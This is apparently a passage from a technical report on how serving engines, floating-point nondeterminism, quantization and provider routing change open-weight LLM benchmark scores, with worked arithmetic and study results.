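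Ollama had the lowest score in all three cases where the gap exceeded six points. Pape and colleagues traced much of the gap to two of Ollama's defaults. One of them added an extra start-of-text token to the prompt, even in a mode meant to leave the prompt unchanged. Removing the token raised the GSM8K score by 7.4 points for the small DeepSeek model and 8.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which divides the positive raw scores of recent tokens by 1.1, making the engine less likely to reuse them. Suppose a calculation needs a number that has already appeared, with a raw score of 20, and the only alternative is a new token with a score of 19. At a temperature of 1, the model would pick the right number 73% of the time. The penalty lowers that number's score to 18.2 and its probability to 31%. Turning the penalty off raised the small DeepSeek model's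 GSM8K score by 11.7 points. The gains from the two fixes add up to more than the 16.6-point gap, so they presumably overlap.

People mostly use Ollama on their own computers, so the headline figure is more relevant to self-hosting than to commercial providers. The gaps between vLLM and SGLang, which providers commonly use, were much smaller. On four of the models, the two engines scored within 3.5 points of each other on every benchmark. The engine also rarely changed the models' ranking, which matched the reference in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark.

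Safety results can depend on the engine too. The small DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards) varied by 8.9 points between engines. Readers often can't check for such effects. Among 2,257 papers that ran open-weight models locally and released no code, only 36% named the engine.

### Why rounding can change the text

Engines can still produce different results when all their settings match, because computers round as they add, which makes the total depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,004 again, so the total is also rounded to 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

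A serving engine does millions of such additions, and their order can depend on how many requests it processes together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that each GPU core can add up a whole sum by itself in a large batch, but in a small batch some cores would be idle, so the engine may split each sum between several cores and then combine the parts. The arithmetic behind the answer to an evaluator's question can therefore vary slightly with how many other customers are using the server.

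These tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example from two runs of the same question at temperature zero. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The ratio in the first run is

$$\frac{49.75}{43.91} \approx 1.133 \approx e^{0.125}$$

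The formula for token probabilities implies that the two raw scores were 0.125 apart in the first run and practically equal in the second. The model was using BF16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the raw scores were in that range, a one-step rounding difference in one of them would explain the change.

Once two responses differ by one word, the model continues each from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so this difference wouldn't affect a score, but a similar one early in a long calculation could lead to a different result.

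Engineers can remove this noise by making the engine add numbers in the same order for every batch size. With that change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that results can still differ between types of GPU. Evaluators who host the model themselves can accept the slower speed, but a provider with thousands of customers has little reason to.

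### How much does the noise affect scores?

Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero in twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the small DeepSeek model's scores had a standard deviation of 9.15 points, or nearly three problems. Its answers to the same problem varied in length by about 9,200 tokens on average. Using 32-bit numbers eliminated the variation in both scores and lengths, but it takes about twice the memory and time.

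The noise was much smaller for models that don't reason at length and for larger benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B, which writes short answers, had a standard deviation of 1.7 points on AIME, and the DeepSeek model had one of 1.0 points on MATH500, which has 500 problems. Averaging repeated runs also reduced the noise. When Yuan and colleagues drew tokens at random, the DeepSeek model's average AIME score varied between set-ups by 1.7 points with 16 runs and 0.4 points with 64.

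Evaluators see similar noise on hosted services. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) ran five models ten times on eight tasks, using settings that should have given the same answer every time. Accuracy differed by up to 15 points between runs of the same test.

They also report a gap of up to 70 points between the best and worst possible performance. The best case counts a question as right if any of the ten runs got it right, and the worst case counts it as wrong if any run got it wrong. The scores of the actual runs did not differ by that much. An earlier version, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), reports that Llama-3-8B gave repeatable results on the team's own GPUs with the speed optimizations off. This suggests that the variation came from the hosting rather than the model.

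Pinning requests to one provider doesn't remove the variation. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) used eight models on OpenRouter to label the ideology of sentences from British political manifestos, 100 times per sentence at temperature zero. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. For five of the models, most of the variation arose within providers rather than between them. On the researchers' own hardware, the labels never changed.

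The 26% figure sounds worse than it is, because a sentence counts as inconsistent if even one of its 100 labels differs. If every label had a 1% chance of differing, only 37% of sentences would get the same label all 100 times. An average over many sentences could still be quite stable.

### Bugs, choices and noise

The measured effects fall into three rough groups:

| Kind | Cause | Measured effect |
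| --- | --- | --- |
| Bug | Azure ignored the effort setting | 13 points on AIME 2025 |
| Bug | Template and parser faults with Kimi K2 | 78% fewer valid tool calls than after the fixes |
| Bug | Test software recorded rejected requests as answers | A false score of 0% |
| Configuration | Extra start-of-text token | 5 to 8 points on GSM8K |
| Configuration | Repetition penalty of 1.1 | 2 to 12 points on GSM8K |
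| Numerical noise | Engine optimizations such as caching | Up to 3.5 points on GPQA Diamond |
| Numerical noise | Different GPUs and batch sizes, one run of 30 problems | Standard deviation of 2 to 9 points |
| Numerical noise | Different GPU counts and batch sizes, 64 runs of 30 problems | Standard deviation below 1 point |

These groups of causes overlap. Kimi K2's first bug came from a deliberate security rule in vLLM, and an evaluator who doesn't know about a repetition penalty would probably call it a bug. Only someone who controls the server can avoid the noise. The figures for bugs come from cases bad enough for someone to investigate, so a typical bug may have a smaller effect.

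Repeating a test reduces noise but doesn't correct a bug or a bad setting. Artificial Analysis ran AIME 2025 on Azure 32 times, and every run mistakenly used medium reasoning effort. More runs would only have made the score for medium effort more precise.

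## Does quantized serving invalidate an evaluation?

Quantization rarely invalidates a benchmark score on its own. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 hardly changes scores, and some recent models were released with 4-bit weights. Scores are more doubtful when a provider compresses a model to 4 bits after training, especially on hard problems that need long reasoning. Even then, there is stronger evidence that compression makes answers longer than that it makes more of them wrong.

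### Rounding four weights

A quantized model stores each weight as a small whole number, and a group of weights shares one scale. Four bits allow 16 different values, which is enough for the whole numbers from −7 to 7. If the largest weight in a group is 1.40 in size, the scale $s$ is 1.40 / 7 = 0.2. The software divides each weight $w$ by the scale and rounds the result, then multiplies by the scale again when the model runs:

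$$q = \text{round}(w/s), \qquad \hat{w} = s\,q$$

| Original weight | Divided by 0.2 | Stored number | Recovered weight | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.62 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| −0.35 | −1.75 | −2 | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| 0.08 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| −1.40 | −7 | −7 | −1.40 | 0 |

Rounding changes each weight by at most half the scale, or 0.1 here. The model multiplies its weights by inputs and adds up the products. With inputs of 1, −1, 2 and 0.5, the original weights give 0.43 and the rounded ones give 0.30. Eight bits allow whole numbers from −127 to 127, so the scale shrinks to 0.011 and the same sum comes to 0.424. A real layer adds thousands of products, and many of the rounding errors cancel out.

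One very large weight can make the other weights in its group much less precise. If the −1.40 were −14, the scale would be 2 and the other three weights would all round to zero. Smaller groups confine this error to fewer weights but need more scales. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* gives the true size of NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, as (4 × 16 + 8) / 16 = 4.5 bits per weight, because every 16 weights share an 8-bit scale.

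Simple rounding treats every weight separately. More careful methods first run sample text through the model. GPTQ uses this text to reduce the error in each layer's output, and AWQ uses it to find and protect the weights that matter most. A provider can also round the activations, the intermediate values the model computes for each question. Together AI, which sells quantized endpoints, says activations are harder to round because a few of them are very large.

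Customers can't see most of these choices. OpenRouter's *PublicEndpointQuantization* lists the labels an endpoint can have, from "int4" and "fp4" up to "fp32", plus "unknown". A label gives the number format but not the rounding method, the sample text or whether the provider also rounded the activations.

### Memory and cost

A model with $P$ parameters at $b$ bits each needs $P \times b / 8$ bytes for its weights. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 takes up about 744 GB at 8 bits, which implies about 744 billion parameters:

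| Bits per weight | Memory for GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- |
| 16 | 1,488 GB |
| 8 | 744 GB |
| 4.5 (4 bits plus scales) | 419 GB |
| 4 | 372 GB |

*Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, a post on the blog collectgarbage, reports that the provider Umans needed about 420 GB per copy in NVFP4, so the arithmetic holds up in practice.

For the largest models, quantization determines how many servers each copy needs. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8* gives the size of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 as 4.9 TB at 16 bits and 2.6 TB at 8 bits. A server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs has about 2.3 TB of memory, so the 16-bit version needs three servers and the 8-bit version needs two. At 4.5 bits, the weights would take up 1.35 TB and fit on one server, leaving nearly a terabyte of memory for customers' conversations.

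Smaller weights also make each token cheaper, because the GPU spends much of its time reading weights from memory. *B300*, a set of measurements from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compares the cost of running Qwen 3.5 397B at two precisions on the same chip. At about 96 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost \$0.34 in 8-bit floating point (FP8) and \$0.14 in 4-bit (FP4), or 59% less. At higher speeds, the saving fell to 53%. On SemiAnalysis' *B200* page, FP4 also cost 53% less for GLM 5/5.1.

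The saving from FP4 depends on the hardware. For Llama 3.3 70B on an AMD chip, SemiAnalysis' *MI355X* page shows FP4 and FP8 costing almost the same at one speed, but at a higher speed FP4 cost \$0.38 and FP8 cost \$0.27.

### Models released with 4-bit weights

Most quantization happens after training, when rounding the finished weights produces an approximation of the original model. Developers can instead simulate the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. When they publish the resulting 4-bit weights, an endpoint that runs those weights is running the original model.

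Together AI and collectgarbage both place DeepSeek V4 in this group. The size of V4 Flash is consistent with that, since 160 GB for 284 billion parameters is 4.5 bits each. The mostly 4-bit gpt-oss-120b is another example. Thinking Machines Lab used 4-bit arithmetic in part of Inkling 2 Small throughout training, but kept 8 bits for the calculations that update the weights.

When a model is published with 4-bit weights, a provider that converts them to 8 or 16 bits uses more memory but can't add any detail, so a higher number on the label doesn't mean a more faithful copy. An evaluator who rejects every "fp4" endpoint for DeepSeek V4 Flash may therefore be rejecting the endpoints closest to what DeepSeek published.

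### Evidence that scores hold up

The broadest study, *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024), compared 16-bit Llama 3.1 models with 8-bit and 4-bit versions in more than 500,000 individual evaluations. The table gives each version's score as a share of the 16-bit score on two sets of academic tests. The harder set includes expert science questions and advanced mathematics.

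| Model | FP8, easier tests | 4-bit, easier tests | FP8, harder tests | 4-bit, harder tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.3% | 98.7% | 101.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.7% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100.1% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 98.9% |

FP8 made almost no difference. The 4-bit versions lost a little more on the harder tests, but even the smallest model kept 96.1% of its score, dropping only 1.1 points, from 27.6 to 26.5. The 4-bit versions rounded only the weights and kept activations at 16 bits.

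Llama 3.1 doesn't reason at length, so Kurtić and colleagues also tested six reasoning models, with 20 answers to each question. With FP8, every model kept at least 99% of its original score. With four-bit weights, five models kept 97% or more, and the smallest, which has 1.5 billion parameters, kept 93.5%. That model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 30.1% to 24.6%. The researchers tuned their quantization carefully and attribute the larger losses in some earlier studies to poor tuning. A provider that tunes less carefully might not match their results.

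In October 2026, OpenRouter tested Qwen3.8-27B at several precisions on 240 tasks. Success rates ranged from 98.3% to 99.2%, a difference of two tasks.

In *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, Migdał ran harder tests on the same model, using rented GPUs, for about \$3,000. The 4-bit version matched the 16-bit one on GPQA Diamond, IFBench and the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the 16-bit version left many tasks unsolved. The 2-bit version scored somewhat lower on GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench and wrote about a quarter more tokens on the coding tasks that both versions solved. The 1-bit versions did about as well as random guessing on GPQA Diamond. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so a single run could easily miss a loss of a few points at 4 bits.

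Moustafa looked at real endpoints instead. For a month, Moustafa had restricted DeepSeek requests to providers that declared FP8. In September 2026, Moustafa then compared the declared precision of each endpoint for DeepSeek V4 Flash with its scores on OpenRouter's board. The medians work out as follows:

| Declared precision | Endpoints with a GPQA score | Median, GPQA Diamond | Median, τ²-Bench Airline |
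| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fp4 | 5 | 87.9% | 74.1% |
| fp8 | 11 | 89.0% | 75.4% |
| bf16 (16-bit) | 1 | 85.8% | 74.9% |
| unknown | 10 | 87.6% | 75.0% |

The FP8 endpoints scored about one point higher than the FP4 ones, but the FP8 scores ranged from 70.5% to 90.0% on GPQA Diamond. The three lowest scorers in this comparison were an FP4 host, an FP8 host and one that didn't declare its precision. An endpoint's precision label would therefore barely help an evaluator predict its score.

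We can't tell from this whether quantizing after training is harmless, because V4 Flash was a 4-bit model to begin with. The other model Moustafa tested, GLM-5.3-Flash, had only one declared FP4 host, DeepInfra, which scored higher than 13 of the 14 FP8 hosts on GPQA Diamond but lower than seven of nine on the airline test. The labels are also unreliable. Moustafa's chart listed DeepSeek's own V4 Flash endpoint as "unknown", but collectgarbage had listed it as FP8 a few weeks earlier.

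### The August 2026 audit

The main evidence against 4-bit endpoints comes from collectgarbage's August 2026 audit of GLM-5.2. Z.ai released that model in FP8, and other companies later compressed it to FP4. collectgarbage pre-registered the audit, fixing the main question and the definitions before collecting the data.

Collectgarbage ran 30 hard mathematics problems three times each at Z.ai's own endpoint and at two FP4 endpoints, mainly to test whether FP4 causes more runaways, which are answers that reach the 65,536-token limit without giving a result. The customer pays for every token in a runaway. The audit also divided the total bill at each endpoint by the number of problems solved there.

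| Endpoint | List price per output token | Solved, out of 90 | Runaways | Cost per solved problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z.ai (FP8) | Reference | 88 | 0 | Reference |
| DeepInfra (FP4) | 32% lower | 82 | 3 | 11% higher |
| Parasail (FP4) | The same | 85 | 2 | 40% higher |

The difference in runaways was not statistically significant. If FP4 had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large half the time for Parasail and a quarter of the time for DeepInfra. If the true rate is about 3% at an FP4 endpoint and zero at Z.ai, an audit would need roughly 280 answers per endpoint, instead of 90, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

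The cost figures depend almost entirely on those five runaways. Parasail's two made up 27% of its bill, and without them its average request would have cost only 1% more than Z.ai's. DeepInfra's three made up more than a third of its bill, by the same arithmetic. Without them, DeepInfra would have cost roughly 29% less per solved problem than Z.ai, close to its advertised discount. The 11% and 40% reflect what collectgarbage paid, but another 90 requests could give very different figures.

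Collectgarbage's choice of problems also favoured Z.ai. Collectgarbage started with 45 candidates and kept only those that Z.ai's FP8 endpoint solved in one attempt. The endpoint ran away on four candidates during this screening, so runaways happen at FP8 too, but the screening removed those four problems. As collectgarbage says, the audit measures what FP4 loses on problems that the FP8 endpoint can handle. It can't show problems that only an FP4 endpoint would have solved.

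The result for length is stronger. Excluding runaways, DeepInfra's answers were typically about 6% longer than Z.ai's to the same problem, and its reasoning was 8% longer. Both differences were larger than chance would explain. Parasail's answers were about 7% longer, a borderline result. In an earlier pilot on easy problems, the same endpoints showed no typical difference in length. A statistical comparison of the text also distinguished both FP4 endpoints from Z.ai's, but not from each other.

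Collectgarbage ran the same tests on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Answers from two FP4 endpoints, one of them DeepInfra's, were within 3.5% of the length of DeepSeek's own, and the text comparison found no clear difference. This makes it less likely that DeepInfra's general setup caused the longer GLM answers. One of the V4 Flash endpoints had a runaway, so runaways can also occur in a model trained for 4 bits.

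Both FP4 endpoints for GLM-5.2 in the audit differ from Z.ai's in precision, but they also run on other companies' software, and Z.ai may use a prompt or setting that it doesn't publish. A third-party FP8 endpoint would have helped to separate these explanations, but the audit doesn't have one.

### Do the findings conflict?

Most of the apparent conflict comes from how much each test could detect. With 240 tasks and a success rate $p$ of about 98.75%, the smallest difference between two precisions that would be unlikely to arise by chance is roughly

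$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{240}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.9875 \times 0.0125}{240}} \approx 0.020$$

or two points, about five tasks. This formula is rough when failures are so rare. An exact test on the same tasks would need at least six that one precision solved and the other didn't, or 2.5 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a loss, the true loss would have to be between four and five points. OpenRouter's test therefore makes a large loss on those tasks unlikely but leaves room for the small losses that Kurtić and colleagues found.

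A loss of ability is also harder to detect on an easy benchmark than on a hard one. Suppose quantization cuts the odds of success on every task by a third. A model that solved half of the tasks would now solve 40%, but a model that solved 99% would still solve 98.5%, or about one task fewer out of 240.

The audit's accuracy results are also consistent with a small loss. DeepInfra missed eight answers out of 90, Parasail five and Z.ai two. Excluding runaways, the counts are five, three and two, and differences that small could easily be chance. Nvidia tested an FP4 version of GLM-5.2 on five benchmarks, and the largest drop was 0.81 points. As collectgarbage points out, Nvidia reported accuracy but not the resources used to reach it.

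A model can keep its score while writing more. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, measured both on six reasoning benchmarks. The table shows how four ways of compressing a model to 4 bits changed its average accuracy and the length of its reasoning:

| 4-bit method | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B length | Qwen3-30B accuracy | Qwen3-30B length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
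| Simple rounding | −11.3 points | +42.5% | +0.8 points | +43.0% |
| GPTQ | −0.9 | +12.0% | −0.2 | +3.7% |
| AWQ | +0.7 | +8.2% | −0.7 | +14.4% |
| HQQ | −1.8 | +6.0% | +2.5 | +3.9% |

Simple rounding left the larger model's accuracy intact but made its reasoning 43% longer. The extra text can cancel out the speed gained from quantization. Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds to finish one benchmark with 4-bit weights and 285 seconds at 16 bits, although the 4-bit version generated each token faster.

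The individual figures are noisy because Lian and colleagues used at most 100 questions per benchmark, and the 2.5-point gain from HQQ is more likely to be luck than an improvement. All eight length changes are positive, which is harder to attribute to chance. But the four changes for each model are measured against the same 16-bit run, so if that run's outputs were unusually short, all four would be inflated.

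The 6% to 8% increase in the audit is near the lower end of this range. Longer answers are also consistent with the findings of Kurtić and colleagues, who compared text from the original and quantized versions of their larger models. On a scale from 0 to 1, word overlap was only 0.7, while similarity in meaning was 0.96. Two endpoints can therefore produce measurably different text and still be equally accurate. Ordinary numerical noise in serving also causes some of that difference.

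Extra length can also push answers past an output cap. If quantization makes every answer 7% longer and the cap is 32,000 tokens, the cap cuts off every answer that would have been longer than about 29,900 tokens without quantization.

The effect of 4-bit serving depends on which values the provider rounds. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) tested a small reasoning model that solved 85.6% of a set of mathematics problems at 16 bits. Rounding only the weights to 4 bits largely preserved its accuracy. When they also rounded the activations and the stored context (the KV cache) to 4 bits, the model solved only 66.4%, and its reasoning grew from 5,200 tokens to 8,000.

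The sample text used for calibration can also matter. Lian and colleagues compressed Qwen3-4B to 3 bits with GPTQ, varying only that text. The model averaged 28% when calibrated on Wikipedia articles and 65% when calibrated on worked mathematics. The declared precision of the endpoints here is higher than 3 bits, and the effect is probably smaller at 4 bits. But two providers using the same method at the same precision could still serve noticeably different models if they calibrate on different text.

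Lotfi and colleagues also suggest why longer reasoning and wrong answers go together under heavy compression. At 3 bits, their small model made 265 errors on 500 problems. In 139 of them, it had reached the right answer and then abandoned it, compared with 19 of the 72 errors at 16 bits. Penalizing words such as "wait" and "but" shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% on average across their models and mostly preserved accuracy. The five runaways in the audit had fewer of these words than normal answers, so the same remedy might not work on them, though five are too few to be sure.

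The studies mostly agree that careful 4-bit quantization after training lowers large models' accuracy on ordinary benchmarks by at most a point or two. The losses are larger for small models and aggressive methods, and quantization often lengthens the reasoning. It may also cause occasional runaway outputs, but nobody has measured that risk well yet.

### When a score can stand for the model

An evaluator needs to know the precision of the published weights as well as that of the endpoint:

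| Published weights | Endpoint | Can the score stand for the model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4-bit | The same 4-bit weights | Yes, as far as quantization is concerned |
| 16-bit | FP8 | Usually, unless a difference of about a point matters |
| 16-bit or 8-bit | 4-bit | For accuracy only, after a comparison with the original on tasks of similar difficulty |
| Any | Undeclared | Not without such a comparison |

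The comparison has to be precise enough to support the claim. Suppose an evaluator wants to report that a 4-bit endpoint beats a rival model by five points. A test that could miss a four-point loss is precise enough, because a loss of that size wouldn't change the ranking. If the models are only two points apart, it could, so the same test isn't enough to establish which one ranks higher. The comparison should also use the same token limit as the evaluation, since a higher limit would let the model finish answers that the evaluation would cut off.

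Accuracy measured on a 4-bit endpoint can hold for the original model even when other results don't. Token counts, time taken, cost per solved task and agent scores under a fixed budget all depend on how the provider compressed the model. An evaluator should report those as results for a named endpoint on a given date. Reported counts of reasoning tokens also need checking, because third-party endpoints in the audit reported only 57% to 68% of the reasoning tokens they returned, although the total they billed for was accurate.

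For someone choosing a service, the endpoint's score is the useful one, even if the original weights would do better. Umans offered GLM-5.2 in NVFP4 for four days in June and withdrew it after users complained that its reasoning was breaking down. A benchmark run on that service could have measured it accurately but understated what GLM-5.2 can do. Umans now serves models only at the precision their developers trained them for.

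## What happens when an endpoint changes after a score is published?

Umans's compressed GLM-5.2 was online for only four days, so nobody can now repeat a test on that service. Most endpoints last longer, but a provider can change one at any time without renaming it. Anyone who repeats a published test after a change may get a different score, even though the weights are the same.

### Fixing the weights but not the service

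An evaluator can identify a set of weights exactly with a hash, a short string that software computes from a file's contents. Changing one bit anywhere in an 865 GB download gives a completely different hash. Hugging Face keeps a history of each model's files and gives every saved version its own hash, which covers the chat template as well as the weights. Moonshot changed Kimi K2's template after release to fix the faults with tool calls, so people who downloaded "Kimi K2" before and after the change got the same weights with different templates. The two downloads have the same model name but different version hashes.

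A hosted endpoint usually has no identifier for the exact setup that served the model. According to OpenRouter's *provider routing* documentation, an endpoint's address can include the provider, a variant such as "fp4", the region and the service tier. It doesn't include the engine version, the template or the date, so a provider could replace its engine and keep the same address.

| What the provider changes | Possible effect on a later score | What an evaluator might notice |
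| --- | --- | --- |
| Engine version | Up or down, sometimes by many points | Different numbers of reasoning tokens |
| Precision | Usually a small change | Longer or shorter answers, or a new label |
| Chat template | Large changes in tool calling | A different input-token count for the same message |
| Output cap | Lower or higher scores on hard questions | Answers that stop at the same length |
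| Content filter | Lower capability scores, higher refusal rates | Many refusals with identical wording |
| Hardware | Slight noise, or more if the test has a time limit | A change in speed |

These clues only help an evaluator who kept the raw responses from the first run.

### Launch week

Providers probably change an endpoint most in the weeks after a model's release, while they are still fixing bugs. Epoch AI considers provider bugs and instabilities the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for newer models. GLM-4.6 was one of these when Epoch AI ran its comparison. Evaluators can't easily wait for fixes, because people want to know how a new model compares as soon as it comes out.

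Endpoint faults at launch can cause early results to rank a new open-weight model too low. Suppose a new model would score 83% on a well-run endpoint and an older one would score 80%. If launch faults lower the new model's score by six points and the older model's endpoint lowers its score by only one, the published scores are 77% and 79%, and the older model appears to be better.

Someone has to run the test again to correct such a score. Artificial Analysis did this for gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and its chart soon showed the higher scores for Azure and Groq. People who had copied the first figures would have had to notice the change themselves. Epoch AI mentions a router bug that has since been mostly fixed, but doesn't say whether anyone revised the scores the bug affected. Retesting can also leave it unclear why a score changed if the test has changed too, as Artificial Analysis' accuracy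 index did between August and November 2026.

Evaluators can try to avoid launch faults by switching providers until one reproduces a known score, as Epoch AI does. In launch week, however, the only known score is often the developer's own. If that score is too high, an evaluator may mistake an accurate result for a provider fault and keep looking. Suppose a developer's GPQA Diamond score is three points too high and an evaluator runs the test once on each of six identical providers. With the variances from the earlier example, each provider has about a 4% chance of reaching the inflated score by luck, and there is a 23% chance that at least one does. An evaluator who accepts that provider's result would wrongly confirm the developer's claim.

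### Was it the model or the provider?

In July 2026, according to Moustafa, Fireworks scored 46% on the airline tool-calling test with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a gap of 30 points. The lowest airline score on the September 7 board is DigitalOcean's 58.4%, but the board has no airline score for Fireworks, so it doesn't show whether Fireworks fixed its tool calling. Fireworks' GPQA Diamond score on that board is 88.9%, close to DeepSeek's own 90.2%, but this is little evidence of how well it handles tool calls.

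The weights had probably changed too. The September board covers a release labelled 0731, presumably for July 31, so the July score probably belongs to an earlier version. The difference between the two scores could therefore reflect improvements in both the model and the service.

Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the scores that the old and new weights would get on a perfect endpoint, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the points lost to the provider on each date. The measured change is

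$$(m_2 - d_2) - (m_1 - d_1) = (m_2 - m_1) + (d_1 - d_2)$$

The first bracket on the right is the improvement in the model, and the second is the improvement in the provider's service. To see how much the two can differ, suppose that Fireworks scored 75% in September, about the median for the board, and that Moustafa measured the 30-point gap from DeepSeek's own API, which would put DeepSeek at about 76% in July.

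| Endpoint | July, earlier weights | September, 0731 weights | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fireworks | 46% | 75% (assumed) | +29 points |
| DeepSeek's own API | About 76% (inferred) | 81.3% | +5 points |

An evaluator who used only Fireworks would report that DeepSeek had improved its model by 29 points. The results from DeepSeek's API suggest that about five of those points came from the new weights and the other 24 from Fireworks fixing its service. This estimate assumes that DeepSeek served both versions equally well. Running the old weights on Fireworks again in September would be a better check. If they scored 70%, the new weights would account for only five of the 29 points.

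The same confusion can hide progress. If a provider introduces a fault that lowers the score by five points just as the developer releases weights that raise it by five, the score doesn't change.

OpenRouter's board also takes time to reflect a change, because its scores are 32-day averages. If a provider's true score jumped from 46% to 75% overnight and OpenRouter ran the test equally often each day, the board would show about 53% after eight days and 60.5% after sixteen. For a month, readers would see a gradual improvement, and the published score would match neither the old service nor the new one.

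### One run, several endpoints

By default, OpenRouter currently sends each request to a randomly chosen provider, with better providers getting larger shares. It judges providers on price, speed, reliability, how often they reject requests and whether their tool calls are well formed, and it updates these measurements within minutes. Much worse providers still get a small share so that OpenRouter can notice if they improve. A provider with a 2% share has a 98% chance of answering at least one of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond.

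The expected score of a mixed run is

$$s = \sum_i w_i\,s_i$$

where $w_i$ is provider $i$'s share of the requests and $s_i$ is its score. The score can change because the shares change, even if every provider's service stays the same.

OpenRouter has also changed the rule that sets each provider's share of requests. Its earlier default favoured cheap providers, weighting them by the inverse square of price. In OpenRouter's example, a provider charging \$1 per million tokens was nine times as likely to get a request first as one charging \$3. Suppose a model scores 78% on a benchmark through the cheaper provider and 88% through the more expensive one. It would score 79% on a run split 90 to 10 between them, and 83% if the new rule gave them equal shares.

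Retries also make the mix uneven. When a request fails, OpenRouter sends it to one of the remaining providers, so questions that one provider can't finish go to another. Suppose provider A fails to return answers to the hardest fifth of the questions and gets 80% of the rest right, and the backup gets 60% of the hard ones right. The run scores 76%. Someone who used only A and counted failures as wrong would get 64%.

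OpenRouter keeps a conversation with the same provider while that provider's cache is warm, which should make agent tasks more consistent. But if one of the agent's tools runs for a long time, the cache could expire, and OpenRouter could send the rest of the task to a different endpoint.

A run can mix endpoints even with fallback switched off. If the evaluator doesn't name a provider, OpenRouter uses whichever one ranks highest, and the ranking can change during the test. A provider's name can also match several endpoints. DeepInfra, for example, offers Gemma 4 31B through an FP8 endpoint and a separate "turbo" one. The evaluator's own settings can also affect the mix, because OpenRouter only considers providers that support the requested answer length. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens may therefore change the group of providers as well as the length of the answers.

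### Unchanged code, different providers

On November 16, 2026, Hugging Face moved to OpenRouter's routing, which changed the default for everyone who used Hugging Face's service to call language models. Hugging Face's *Inference Providers* documentation from August describes the earlier system, which sent requests to the fastest provider unless the user chose otherwise.

| | Before the change | After the change |
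| --- | --- | --- |
| Default provider | The fastest | Chosen by OpenRouter on price, speed and reliability |
| Available providers | 18 partners, including some for images | More than 80 |
| If the provider fails | Another one, once Hugging Face had flagged the first as unavailable | A retry with another provider |
| Choosing a provider by name | Yes | Yes |

らぼまる's *Hugging Face、OpenRouterと連携 オープンウェイト運用強化* (2026), a Japanese news report, quotes Hugging Face as saying that users can still name a provider or turn providers off, and that "your code stays the same". OpenRouter (2026) made a similar promise in August, when it announced that it was joining the payments company Stripe. This stability is enough for most customers, but an evaluator also needs the same code to reach the same service, which may not happen unless the code names a provider.

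The old system didn't guarantee the same provider either, because the fastest one could change from day to day and a new partner such as Baseten could take over requests that had gone to another provider. Choosing the fastest provider also favoured companies that sell fast service, whether or not they suited the test. Cerebras is known for its speed, but Epoch AI had to drop it from the GPQA Diamond test of gpt-oss-120b because its output limit was too low. For some evaluators, the new routing may well give a better score.

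Under the old default rule, an evaluator who knew the providers' speeds could work out where requests had probably gone, but now that selection is random, they need a record of the provider for each request. The August documentation also offered suffixes for choosing the cheapest provider or following the user's own order of preference, and evaluators who relied on those should check that they still work the same way.

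Evaluators also lost a way to find router bugs. Before November, they could send the same test to one provider through Hugging Face and through OpenRouter, and a difference in scores might reveal a fault in one of the routers. Both paths now go through OpenRouter, so evaluators have to call the provider directly to check for such faults.

More reliable routing can make a model appear to have improved. According to figures quoted by らぼまる, OpenRouter's new routing cut capacity errors by 46%, though that may be relative to OpenRouter's earlier rule rather than Hugging Face's router. Suppose 10% of requests used to fail for lack of capacity, the test software doesn't retry, and the scorer counts failures as wrong. A model with a true score of 80% would have scored 72%. A 46% cut would reduce the failures to 5.4% of requests and raise the score to 75.7%.

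### When an endpoint disappears

A provider can also stop offering a model. It may want the GPUs for a newer model, or too few customers may be paying for the old one. Umans was responding to complaints about quality.

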